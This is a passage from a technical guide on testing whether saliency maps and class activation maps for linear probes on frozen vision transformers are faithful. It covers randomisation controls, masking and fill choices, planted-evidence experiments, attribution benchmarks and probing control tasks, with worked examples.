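| Test | What a pass means | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the probe's weights for random ones, or for those of a probe trained on shuffled labels | The map depends on what the probe learned about the class | Most of the pattern comes from the encoder's features, and almost any probe would show it |
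| Randomise the encoder | The map depends on what the encoder learned | The map mostly follows edges and contrast, or the randomisation hardly changed the model |
| Mask pixels and run the encoder again | The score depends on the bright pixels | The score does not need those pixels, or the masked images confused the encoder |
| Plant evidence at a known place | The map can find evidence of this kind | The map is a poor guide to pixels for this encoder and readout |

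### Random weights

The control that needs the least compute keeps the image and the encoder but replaces the probe's weight vector with a random vector $r$ of the same length. For averaged patch tokens, the control map is $r^\top z_i/N$. The tokens are already in memory, so computing maps for a hundred random vectors takes hardly more time than computing one.

Random weights can easily give a map in the shape of the object. A map shows differences between an image's tokens, and these differences may lie mostly along one direction. If 70% of the variance between tokens lies along a single direction and the rest is spread thinly, the maps of two random vectors have a root-mean-square correlation of about 0.5. It would be 0.07 if the variance were spread evenly over the 195 directions available to 196 tokens. So when the dominant direction separates a boat from its background, many weight vectors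 give a boat-shaped map, whatever their class.

High-norm tokens have a similar effect. If two tokens are perpendicular and one has ten times the norm of the other, the higher-norm token has the larger absolute dot product with about 94% of random weight vectors. A map computed before the final layer norm can therefore have extreme values at high-norm tokens for almost any probe.

The comparison should use the typical size of the correlations, ignoring their sign, because the vectors $r$ and $-r$ are equally likely and give opposite maps. Signed correlations therefore average out to zero even if the pattern is the same every time. Taking absolute values of the maps themselves, however, loses information. In the four-token example, the weights (−1, 0.5) change the products from 4, 1, −1 and −2 to −4, −1, 1 and 2. The absolute values are identical, although every token that counted for the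 class now counts against it.

Retrained probes from the stability check show how much agreement to expect between two probes that have learned the same class. If their maps correlate with the original map at 0.95 and random maps correlate with it at 0.2, the original map depends strongly on the class. If random maps reach 0.8, most of the visible pattern would appear for any class.

Random maps also provide a baseline for localisation. The test scores the trained probe's map against a box around the object, then scores 100 random maps, using the better of the two signs for each. If 12 of the random maps do at least as well as the trained probe's, the p-value is 13/101, or about 0.13, which is weak evidence that the good localisation is related to the class.

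Maps from different class-token probes unavoidably agree to some extent. The direct contributions of every probe contain the same attention weights, so a patch that receives no attention has a value of zero in every map.

### Shuffled labels

A random-weight control doesn't account for how training shapes a probe's weights. A shuffled-label control accounts for this by training a new probe in exactly the same way, but with the training labels permuted, and drawing its map for the same images.

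The accuracy of a probe trained on shuffled labels needs checking before its maps are compared. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports this control for 1,000-class probes at every layer of three sizes of transformer. Test accuracy was between 0.02% and 0.20%, close to the 0.1% expected by chance. Much higher accuracy would suggest a leak between training and test data. The experiment supports the probe accuracy figures, but it did not compare maps, so it is not evidence that any heatmap is faithful.

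A control probe trained on shuffled labels should use the same penalty, optimiser and number of training steps as the real probe. With least squares and no penalty, shuffled labels give the largest weights along the directions in which the pooled features vary least, because the data constrain the weights least there. A strong penalty reverses this, so the largest weights lie along the directions in which the features vary most. A control with a different penalty can therefore produce a map that looks quite different from the real one for reasons unrelated to the labels.

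If the maps agree in either control, an exact map is still arithmetically correct, but it can't support the claim that the pattern is specific to "boat". Passing both controls doesn't show that the map's values come from the pixels at those positions, because the map in the two-patch mixing example would also change if the weights did.

### Maps without any class

A map can locate objects well without using a class. In *LaFAM*, Karjauv and Albayrak (2024) computed a "label-free activation map" by averaging all the channels of a convolutional network's last layer at each position, then rescaling and enlarging the result. This is a class activation map in which every channel has the same weight.

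The comparison with Grad-CAM used a ResNet-50 classifier and human-drawn object masks. It included only images with a single labelled class, 11,294 from ImageNet-S and 753 from PASCAL VOC. All scores are percentages.

| Metric | What it measures | ImageNet-S: Grad-CAM, LaFAM | VOC: Grad-CAM, LaFAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | How often the brightest point is on the object | 94.0, 90.7 | 90.8, 91.2 |
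| Relevance mass | Share of the map's total value inside the mask | 50.3, 45.9 | 40.4, 37.1 |
| Relevance rank | Share of the brightest pixels inside the mask, counting as many pixels as the mask has | 62.2, 59.5 | 53.5, 53.9 |
| AUC | How well map values separate object pixels from the rest | 83.1, 80.5 | 82.9, 84.0 |

Using the class improved every ImageNet-S score by less than five points, and on VOC the label-free map scored higher in three of the four comparisons. A high score on images with one main object is therefore little evidence that a map explains a classification. Images with several objects are a better test because a class-specific map should highlight a different region when the class changes, which a label-free map cannot do.

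The channel average does not transfer directly to vision transformers. The ResNet's ReLU makes all its activations non-negative, so a large average means strong activity. In a transformer, layer normalisation gives every token an average entry of zero before the learned scale and offset are applied, so the averaged map would be blank. After they are applied, the average depends on learned values unrelated to how active a position is. A more suitable label-free map plots each patch token's position along the main direction of variation among the image's normalised patch tokens. If this map looks like the probe's map, the figure should show both.

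### Randomising the encoder

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and moving down one block at a time, and compared the new maps with the original. In a separate version, they randomised only one layer.

Grad-CAM's maps changed when the weights were randomized, so it passed. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when much of the network was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which has no trained weights.

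Integrated gradients and input times gradient gave less clear results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks were randomised, and the rank correlation between absolute values remained high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A reader looking only at the outline would miss that the maps no longer matched the originals on which parts of the bird counted for or against the class.

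Randomising a frozen encoder and its probe from the top down starts with the probe's weights, so the first step is the random-weight control. That step can account for most of the change in the map. When Jeanneret and colleagues tested their Hindered Transformer this way, randomising the linear classifier alone brought the correlation with the original map below 0.5, and randomising further layers changed the correlation little.

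Randomizing the encoder's weights allows two useful comparisons. Keeping the trained probe shows whether the map depends on the encoder's weights. Training a new probe on the random encoder shows how much of the pattern the architecture and the image can produce by themselves. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the second control for linear probes that label each patch as object or background. It also reports a probe trained on position alone, which is a sensible baseline when most photographs have the object in the middle. For a class activation map, the average map over many other images can serve the same purpose.

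### Why a bigger change is not a better result

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that changing the model should change the map, but they object to ranking methods by how much the map changes. In their experiments on 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backpropagation did badly in the randomisation test. But when they blurred the regions that each map ranked highest, Guided Backpropagation predicted the fall in the class score much better than plain gradients, input times gradient and integrated gradients did. Several versions of LRP also beat those three in this test.

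Noise explains part of this mismatch. The structural similarity index, a common measure of how alike two images are, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the two maps in a small window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance near zero, so their similarity is close to zero. A method that returned random numbers would pass with an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which gives gradient-based methods an unearned advantage.

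A faithful map should also keep some of its structure after randomisation. Let $\phi$ be the layers that are not randomised and $g$ the layers above them, so that the score is $g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ does not depend on a pixel, neither does the score, whatever $g$ is, and the map's value at that pixel should be near zero before and after randomisation. With a probe, $\phi$ is the whole frozen encoder. Pixel-level maps for a trained and a random probe therefore have to be near zero at the same pixels, those the encoder ignores, and this agreement is not a fault. Binder and colleagues also show that strongly activated features are likely to keep contributing strongly under random weights, much as tokens with large norms do.

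Residual connections add to the effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were clearly correlated because the connection around the layer still carried the old features. The LRP map hardly changed, as a faithful map should when those features still contribute to the output.

Every attention and MLP step in a vision transformer has a residual connection, so a randomised block with small weights adds little to each token and may barely change the encoder's output. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes an alternative, shuffling a layer's trained weights, which keeps them at their usual size. With either method, one should compare the logits before and after, because an unchanged map is a problem only if the logits have changed substantially.

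Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects the map, not to choose between two methods that both pass. They also doubt that it measures anything about a well-trained model in use, because nobody would deploy a partly random network. That seems too dismissive when a map is claimed to show what training taught the encoder. However, passing the test is no evidence that the bright pixels matter, and showing that they do requires an experiment on the image.

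### Deleting tokens after the encoder or patches before it

A deletion test removes parts of the image in order from highest map value to lowest and records the score after each step. If the map ranks the parts well, the score falls quickly and the area under the score curve is small. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the parts in the same order, so a good map gives a large area.

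Deleting tokens after the encoder is not a useful test of an exact map of averaged patch tokens. Setting token $i$ to zero lowers the logit by exactly its map value, so no order can lower the score faster than going from the highest map value to the lowest. In the four-token example, this order takes the logit from 1.0 to 0, −0.25, 0 and finally 0.5, which is the bias. The curve repeats the arithmetic behind the map, so reporting it as a successful faithfulness test shows only that the code works.

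The informative version removes patches from the image and runs the encoder again. For averaged patches, comparing the two kinds of deletion even measures how far attention has moved the evidence:

1. Choose a set of patches and average the original final tokens of all the others. Compute the logit from this average.
2. Remove the same patches before the first layer, run the encoder on the rest, and compute the logit again.
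3. Subtract the first logit from the second. The difference is the effect of the missing patches on the tokens that remain.

In the two-patch mixing example, removing the boat raises the logit from 5 to 7 in step 1 but lowers it to 0 in step 2. A small difference between the two steps' results would mean that the token-level map is a reasonable guide to these pixels, at least for this set of patches.

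Random patches are the usual baseline, but the comparison is not quite fair because they are scattered over the whole image and damage every object a little, while the brightest patches often form a compact region. Moving that region's outline to another part of the image gives a baseline with the same size and shape.

Redundant evidence can make a good map fail a masking test. Suppose a photograph contains two boats and either would be enough for a high score. Both contribute to the logit at the token level, but masking one barely changes the score, while masking both lowers it sharply. It is therefore worth masking groups of patches as well as single ones, and running insertion together with deletion.

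### What to put in the gap

Masking part of a photograph with black squares makes it unlike most of the images the encoder was trained on. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out pixels pushes predictions towards unrelated classes and hinders the model's use of the parts that are still visible. It also reports that this bias made maps from LIME, a method that builds them from the model's response to masked images, indistinguishable from random ones.

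A blurred fill keeps the colours and looks less strange, but it may leave the evidence in place, because blurred water still looks like water. When Jeanneret and colleagues tested maps on photographs of cars, the deletion area for their model's own map was 0.09 with a zero fill and 0.20 with a blurred one, and Grad-CAM's rose from 0.13 to 0.26. The same map came first with both fills, but areas measured with different fills cannot be compared.

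A cleaner option for vision transformers is to drop a patch's token before the first layer and keep the position embeddings of the others, which works because self-attention accepts any number of tokens. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* reports that this substantially reduces the bias. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples in which vision transformers still classify the image correctly with tokens removed, while a ResNet-50 misclassifies the masked image as another plausible class.

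Attention masking has nearly the same effect. It keeps the token in the sequence but stops the other tokens from attending to it. If the probe averages patch tokens, the average also has to exclude the masked ones, or they will still contribute to the score.

Dropping patches and filling them in both have flaws. When patches are dropped, the positions of the remaining tokens still reveal the outline of the gap, so a boat-shaped hole could itself suggest a boat. Encoders with windowed attention also need a complete grid, so tokens can't just be removed. Running the test both with dropped patches and with one standard fill, such as blur, shows whether the conclusion depends on the method.

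### The breast MRI study

Poolpol and colleagues showed how much the fill can matter. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts, labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and divided them by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. In their classifier, a second transformer combined the DINOv3 features of each scan's slices. They tested seven kinds of map, removing 5% of the patches at a time.

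Three of the four ways of removing a patch replaced its pixels with a black value darker than anything in the test scans, an equally extreme white value, or the darkest value in the same scan. The fourth was attention masking. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for class-specific maps, where lower is better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
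|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

(Gradient attention rollout is attention rollout with class gradients added.)

With black patches, every method's area was within about 0.01 of the area for a random order. The random order's area was also much lower than with attention masking, so confidence fell quickly wherever the black patches were placed. Attention masking separated the methods clearly. Someone who had tried only black patches might have concluded that all the maps were useless.

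The order of the two best methods also depended on how patches were removed and which metric was used. Gradient attention rollout was slightly ahead with black patches, Grad-CAM was ahead with the two other fills, and they tied with attention masking. Over the first 30% of removed patches, gradient attention rollout led with a score of 0.110, against 0.117 for Grad-CAM. For insertion, Grad-CAM led with 0.637, against 0.621 for gradient attention rollout. These gaps are small compared with the confidence intervals, so the study gives no good reason to prefer either method. With attention masking, both beat a random order by a large margin.

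Poolpol and colleagues also warn against comparing class-specific maps with maps that ignore the class. Plain attention maps are the same for all three diagnoses, so they are at a disadvantage when the test tracks the score of one diagnosis. To correct for this, they averaged each class-specific map over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 of last-layer attention. They concluded that part of Grad-CAM's advantage came from being class-specific. However, the averaged version also used absolute gradients, and losing the sign may explain some of the increase.

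The maps' appearance predicted these results poorly. On a malignant scan, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, yet their deletion scores differed widely. Grad-CAM produced the most diffuse of these maps but had one of the two best scores.

The study covers one task and one fairly inaccurate model. Poolpol and colleagues are right that a map should describe even a poor model correctly, but the ranking may differ for a more accurate one. The numbers don't apply directly to a linear probe, because of the second transformer, but the advice about fills does, because the masking happens at the encoder's input.

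### Planting evidence at a known place

None of these tests has a correct answer to compare the map with. We can create one by designing a task in which we know what part of the image determines the label. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks in which every image contains two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one determines the label. One model was trained to classify the shape and another the digit. Each model's maps highlighted the object that determined its label and differed from a random model's maps.

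The paper also reports that both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients passed the randomisation test on these tasks. So whether a method passes depends partly on the images. When an image contains only one object, a map has little else to highlight, whether or not the model is trained.

Frozen encoders make planted evidence cheap to test, because only the probe needs training. A suitable experiment has these steps:

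1. Paste a small orange disc at a random position in half of a set of photographs. Independently, paste a blue disc of the same size in half of them.
2. Train one probe to detect the orange disc and another to detect the blue one, with the encoder, readout and training settings of the probe under study.
3. On new images with both discs, paint out the orange disc and check that the orange probe's score collapses. Paint out the blue disc and check that its score hardly changes.
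4. Draw both probes' maps for the original images and measure how much of each map's positive value lies on each disc.

Random positions prevent the probe from relying on one part of the grid, and the blue disc shows whether the map highlights the relevant object or just anything conspicuous. Step 3 is essential because a map that ignores the orange disc is correct if the score does not depend on that disc.

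Suppose that removing the orange disc lowers the logit from 3.1 to 0.2, but the patches under the disc hold only 15% of the map's positive value. The map may still pass the sum check, but it doesn't accurately show which pixels the logit depends on, because attention has moved most of the information about the disc into other tokens. If a pixel-level method finds the disc in the same images, that method is better for claims about pixels.

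The result applies only to the method, the encoder and the readout, because the experiment did not use the deployed probe. A disc is also easier to find than most natural evidence because it is small, compact and unlike anything else in the image. A map that misses the disc deserves little trust, but finding it is not enough, since the map may still fail on evidence that covers a whole lake.

### A benchmark of 13 methods

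In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers, using the same 1,000 ImageNet-S images. The classifiers included a ResNet-50, a standard ViT-B/16, and transformers with windowed, pooled or linear attention. Linear attention replaces the softmax with a formula that takes less compute. Attention rollout and AttnLRP worked only on the ViT-B/16.

The benchmark shows how much a localisation score depends on the metric. In the usual pointing game, a map succeeds if its brightest pixel lies inside the box around the object. These boxes covered 59% of the image on average, so a random point succeeds more than half the time. A stricter metric is the share of the map's total value that lies inside the object's exact outline. The area inside this outline covered 18% of the image on average.

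| Classifier and map | Peak inside the box | Share inside the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.59–0.61 | 0.18 |
| ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| ViT-B/16, input times gradient | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Swin-B (windowed attention), Grad-CAM | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention), Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.27 |

Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on the ViT-B/16, but almost half of the map's value lay outside the object. The share inside was still three times the chance level and the highest of the six methods scored this way on that model. On Swin-B, the peak was inside the box in nearly every image, yet only about half of the map's value was on the object. No method put more than 60% of the map's value on the object for any classifier.

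Other measures of localisation need a baseline too. Jeanneret and colleagues found that the centre of mass of their maps lay inside the bird's bounding box in 93.4% of the CUB test images. A completely flat map would also pass this test often, because its centre of mass is the middle of the image, where the bird usually is.

### Unstable maps and linear attention

Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that gives each position its own weight, calculated from second and third derivatives of the class score. The denominator of these weights can come close to zero. Nishankar and colleagues argue that global attention makes this more likely, because many tokens add terms of different sign to the denominator.

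The stability test added slight noise to each image and measured how much the map changed relative to its size. In a separate run on 100 images, the median change for the ViT-B/16 was 0.24 with Grad-CAM and 2.03 with Grad-CAM++, which reached 523 on the worst image. Grad-CAM++ also gave a constant, useless map for 12 of the images. On Swin-B, whose attention is confined to windows, both methods had a median of 0.18.

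Even for plain Grad-CAM, the result depends on the software. On the ViT-B/16, the average change was 1.94 in the main experiment, which used a standard library, and 0.27 in the separate run, which used the researchers' own code.

A map can be stable without being informative. Attention rollout was the most stable method on the ViT-B/16, at 0.09, because its maps were nearly flat. They peaked inside the box in 64% of images, barely above chance.

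Grad-CAM often highlighted corners and background on the EfficientViT models. Like Swin, these models have a grid of final features, but feature strength varied much less across it. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to linear attention, which lets every position draw on the whole image. But ordinary softmax attention does too, and Grad-CAM worked much better on the ViT-B/16, which uses it. The models also differ in size and other parts of their design, so the cause remains uncertain.

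### Rankings and faithfulness scores

The ranking of methods on one classifier predicted little about their ranking on another. When methods were scored with the pointing game, the average rank correlation between classifiers was 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), and between the ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. A method that ranked first on a convolutional network therefore needs testing again on the encoder being used.

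The benchmark could not rank methods by faithfulness correlation because their results did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). This metric changes random sets of pixels and correlates the change in the score with the total map value of those pixels. The average correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, while the correlations for individual images had a standard deviation of about 0.23.

That does not show that the methods are equally faithful. Each trial changed only 224 features in an image of 50,176 pixels, and each image had 20 trials instead of the software's default of 100. Such small, scattered changes may hardly affect the classifier. A second faithfulness measure, which removed features in order of their map values, came closer to distinguishing the methods (p = 0.011, or 0.055 after correction for testing five metrics). Both tests also used unsigned maps.

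### What carries over to probes

All eight models were complete ImageNet classifiers, with no separately trained probe. Nishankar and colleagues left self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2 for later work. Their scores therefore don't estimate how well a map will work for a DINOv2 probe, because DINOv2's tokens may be more or less local than those of a classifier trained with labels.

The lessons about measurement still apply to frozen encoders. If a box covers 59% of the image, a random point has a 59% chance of landing in it, whichever model produced the map. Freezing the encoder also doesn't change how Grad-CAM++ calculates its weights, so the method's instability is a risk for any class-token probe on a transformer with global attention. For averaged patch tokens, the logit is linear, so its second and third derivatives are zero and the Grad-CAM++ formula divides zero by zero. The exact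 map is available in that case anyway.

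## From a location to a feature of the encoder

A faithful map of a bird probe may be bright over the bird's head, and masking the head may lower the score, as expected from the map. This shows that the location matters, but several features are present there. The head has a red cap, fine feathers and a curved beak. Its token may also hold information about the garden feeder that appears in most of the training photographs, if attention has mixed it in. The contributions of all these features are summed in $w^\top z_i$, so the map can look the same whichever of them the probe uses. Masking the head doesn't separate them, because it removes colour, texture and shape together.

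### What a dark patch can still contain

The map also leaves out most of what each token contains, because it shows only the token's component along $w$. If $w$ has length 1 and a token of length 50 has a cosine of 0.02 with it, their dot product is 1 and the patch looks dark, but the part of the token perpendicular to $w$ has length 49.99. With 768 features, there are 767 independent directions perpendicular to $w$, and changing a token along any of them doesn't change the map. Another class's map could be bright at the same patch.

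A probe can fail at a task even when the tokens contain the answer. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* used images of one small target, a circle or triangle in one of three colours, among 10 to 50 other objects. Linear probes on a frozen SigLIP encoder had to predict the target's colour and shape. A harder version of the test swapped the target's colour or shape with another object's, which left the overall counts of colours and shapes unchanged. A probe passed only if its predictions were correct for both the original and the altered image.

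| What the linear probe reads | Target alone | Both cluttered images right |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder's summary vector | 100.0% | 2.8% |
| Average of all patch tokens | 99.8% | 2.8% |
| Attention pooling with a learned query | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Average of the tokens over the target | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Chance | 16.7% | 2.8% |

The last readout requires the target's location, so it couldn't be deployed, but its 99.3% score shows that the answer was linearly readable at the right tokens. Averaging over all the tokens had diluted it. If a change to the target affects 9 of the 729 tokens, the average moves by only 9/729, or about 1%, of the mean shift in those 9 tokens, while every other object in the scene also affects the average.

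On ordinary cluttered images, the accuracy of the probe on averaged tokens overstated its ability to identify the target. It classified the target correctly in 62.8% of images with 10 to 19 other objects and in 40.4% of those with 40 or more, both well above chance. The researchers attribute this to such probes responding to the colours and shapes in the whole scene. Accuracy rose when more objects had the target's shape and fell when more had the competing shape.

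The same gap appeared in photographs, where two questions asked for the colours of two objects of the same kind, such as the upper and the lower animal. Linear probes answered both questions correctly in 1.8% of cases with averaged tokens and in 16.2% with attention pooling guided by the question. Anyone claiming that an encoder lacks a feature should therefore try a probe that reads the relevant tokens before they are averaged. If that probe succeeds, the result still doesn't show what the probe on averaged tokens used.

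### Decoding a feature and using it

Three claims about the curved beak need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A linear classifier can decode beak shape from the tokens | A new probe, trained on beak labels, does well on new birds and beats suitable controls |
| The species probe uses beak shape | Its score changes when only the beak's shape changes |
| The encoder's own computation uses beak shape | The output of later layers changes when someone removes beak shape from an earlier layer |

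Even if beak shape can be decoded from the tokens, the species probe may not use it, because the probe's weights may be perpendicular to the direction that separates beak shapes. If the probe does use beak shape, that still doesn't show that the encoder uses it. The probe's input is the final tokens, which no later layer of the encoder processes, so a feature that first becomes available there cannot affect the encoder's computation.

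### Control tasks

A successful probe for beak shape may have learned something else. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in ELMo, an early language model. Their probes assigned one of 45 parts of speech to each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

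A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer was about as accurate on the real task (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words.

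A control task gives every member of a group the same random label, unlike the shuffled-label control for maps. This suits bird attributes, which datasets often assign to whole species. If a beak probe is 92% accurate and a probe for a random attribute of each species is 88% accurate, most of the beak probe's accuracy could come from recognising species. A map for "curved beak" might then cover the whole bird. Testing on species absent from the training set is a stricter check, because a probe can't predict their random attributes.

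*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind control tasks that the representation contributes nothing when labels are random. If that were true, a probe should be able to learn the task from any representation. But recognising a word, or a bird species, depends on what the encoder has put into the vector. The paper's own probe, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on a control task, although other tests in the paper suggested that it was the most selective of the probes compared.

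A probe trained on natural photographs can have high selectivity while relying on a feature that only correlates with its target. For example, a boat probe that detects only water could be 95% accurate while its accuracy on the control task stays at 50%. The 45-point difference would not be evidence that the representation encodes boats. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far for such probes when it takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. Control tasks limit the role of memorisation, but correlated features need other tests.

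### Removing a direction

Elazar and colleagues tested whether a language model uses the linguistic properties that a probe can decode from its representation. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cites, they removed a property from the representation and measured how much worse the model predicted words. They found that high probe accuracy did not mean the model used the property for its predictions.

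*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) divides amnesic probing into four questions: whether the model contains the property, whether it performs worse without the property, whether that loss is greater than the loss from removing the same amount of random information, and whether explicitly adding the property back restores performance. The original method repeatedly trained a classifier and removed its direction, which can remove more than the property. Mean projection removes only the direction between the averages of the two groups, such as images with and without water. LEACE seeks the smallest change that prevents any linear classifier from recovering the property.

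For a probe on averaged patch tokens, removing a direction also produces a map. If $u$ is a direction of length 1, removing it turns token $z_i$ into $z_i - (u^\top z_i)\,u$, and its product with the probe's weights falls by

$$(w^\top u)(u^\top z_i)$$

In the four-token example, $w = (1, -0.5)$. If $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ is the direction for water, then $w^\top u = 0.2$.

| Token | Product $w^\top z_i$ | Part along the water direction | Rest |
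|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 0.48 | 3.52 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| (0, 2) | −1 | 0.32 | −1.32 |
| (−2, 0) | −2 | −0.24 | −1.76 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Removing the direction lowers the logit from 1.0 to 0.72. The third token lowers the logit overall, but its water component raises it, which the ordinary map can't show. As with standardised features, the size of the drop depends on the baseline. The tokens' average component along $u$ is 1.4. If the average over the training images is 1.0, setting the component to that average instead of zero lowers the logit by only 0.08.

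A random direction is a weak control. In 768 dimensions its cosine with $w$ is typically about 0.04, so removing it hardly changes any score. Directions for other concepts, such as trees or sky, are a stronger control if images vary about as much along them as along $w$. Even then, removing the "water" direction can also remove part of the "boat" direction when the two overlap.

Removing the water direction from the final tokens tests only the probe. Testing the encoder requires removing the direction from the tokens at an earlier layer, say layer 8, and running the remaining layers. It also requires choosing an output to compare with and without the removal. CLIP has zero-shot predictions, but DINOv2 has no classification task of its own, so one might measure the change in its final class token. If the output doesn't change, one should train a new water probe to check that the later layers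 haven't rebuilt the feature from traces the removal missed.

### The encoder's own class directions

An encoder trained to classify has its own class directions, which are the weights of its output layer. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) applied these weights, which the encoder had learned for the class token, to the patch tokens. The correct ImageNet class scored highest at 60.7% of final patch tokens in ViT-B/32, 72.6% in ViT-L/16 and 52.1% in an encoder trained with average pooling. These results show that the patch tokens contain class information in directions the classifier already uses, although in a class-token model the products of the patch tokens with the weights are not contributions to the score.

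Much of this information comes from other patches. When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between the patch tokens of ViT-B/32, the rate fell from 60.7% to 0.1%. Blocking attention to the class token changed nothing. (The first of these edits is so drastic that it may have broken the encoder in other ways as well.)

They also removed either the object's patches or the background's from the input. Without the object, the share of background tokens that pointed to the correct class fell from 56.2% to 38.7%. More than a third still pointed to the class of an object that was no longer in the image, so these encoders had learned to associate classes with backgrounds. Without the background, the share of object tokens that pointed to the correct class fell from 71.9% to 44.7%.

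Vilas and colleagues then trained a separate linear probe for each token position and layer, with ten images per class. In some of the inner layers, the probes classified images more accurately than the encoder's own class directions did. But when the researchers removed patches in order of the probes' scores, the order did not significantly predict how much the encoder's classification depended on those patches. They concluded that a probe can find class differences that the encoder does not use. The comparison with their own ranking of patches is not entirely fair, because that ranking came from gradients of the class token's attention and so differed from the probes in more than the class directions. The probes also had little training data.

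Self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2 have no output layer for ImageNet classes. The "boat" direction comes from the probe alone, so there is no output-layer direction to check it against.

### Changing one cue at a time

Editing the image shows more directly which feature a probe uses. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* did this for 25 encoders. The researchers trained their object-or-background probes on photographs, then applied them without retraining to images that kept only some cues. In one set, every region kept its outline but received a random texture or colour, so a probe that relied on texture should fail. In another set, a random shape lay on a surrounding background, with sizes and positions chosen so that simple rules about area or the image centre would do badly.

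| Encoder or rule | Photographs | Textures replaced | Surrounded shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-3-L | 98.1% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| DINOv3-B | 97.3% | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 96.2% | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| FlexiViT-B | 95.8% | 85.8% | 78.7% |
| Position in the image alone | 79.8% | 79.8% | 72.1% |
| Area of the region alone | 92.4% | 94.4% | 66.0% |

On the photographs, the four encoders are within 2.3 points of each other in accuracy. Replacing the textures widens the gap to 12.8 points, and FlexiViT-B, which was pretrained to classify ImageNet, loses the most. So probes with nearly the same accuracy on the photographs were relying on different cues.

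One edited set is not enough. The area rule, which uses the true outlines to pick the object by size, beats the probes on nine of the 25 encoders when textures are replaced. High accuracy on those images might therefore come from a preference for regions of a certain size. On the surrounded shapes the rule reaches only 66.0%, so it can't explain the high scores there.

The researchers also trained new probes directly on the edited images. In one set, a curved line divided the image into a convex and a concave region. The DINOv3-B probe trained on photographs picked the convex region as the object for 60.7% of patches, while a probe trained on these images reached 95.8%. For symmetry, the figures for DINOv2-L were 55.2% and 81.8%. The tokens therefore contained far more information about convexity and symmetry than the original probes used. The paper leaves open whether the encoders use figure-ground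 information for anything else.

For the bird probe, one could recolour the cap, smooth the feathers, straighten the beak or replace the background, each on the same few hundred photographs. An edit can affect the score just by leaving visible traces, so each edit needs a control, such as recolouring a part of the wing that shouldn't matter. As with masking, redundant evidence can hide an effect, so changing the cap and the beak together is also useful.

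### Maps of sparse-autoencoder features

Editing images requires a list of candidate features. A sparse autoencoder can suggest some. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each vector as a sum of a few of them. For token $i$,

$$z_i = \sum_l a_{il}\, d_l + c + e_i$$

where $d_l$ is the direction of feature $l$, $a_{il}$ its activation at this token, $c$ a constant offset and $e_i$ the error. Multiplying by $w$ splits the token's value in the map into one term per feature, $a_{il}\,(w^\top d_l)$, and a remainder. An invented bird image might give these values:

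| Token | "Red" | "Curved beak" | "Foliage" | Remainder | Product $w^\top z_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Wing | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Branch | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 1.2 |

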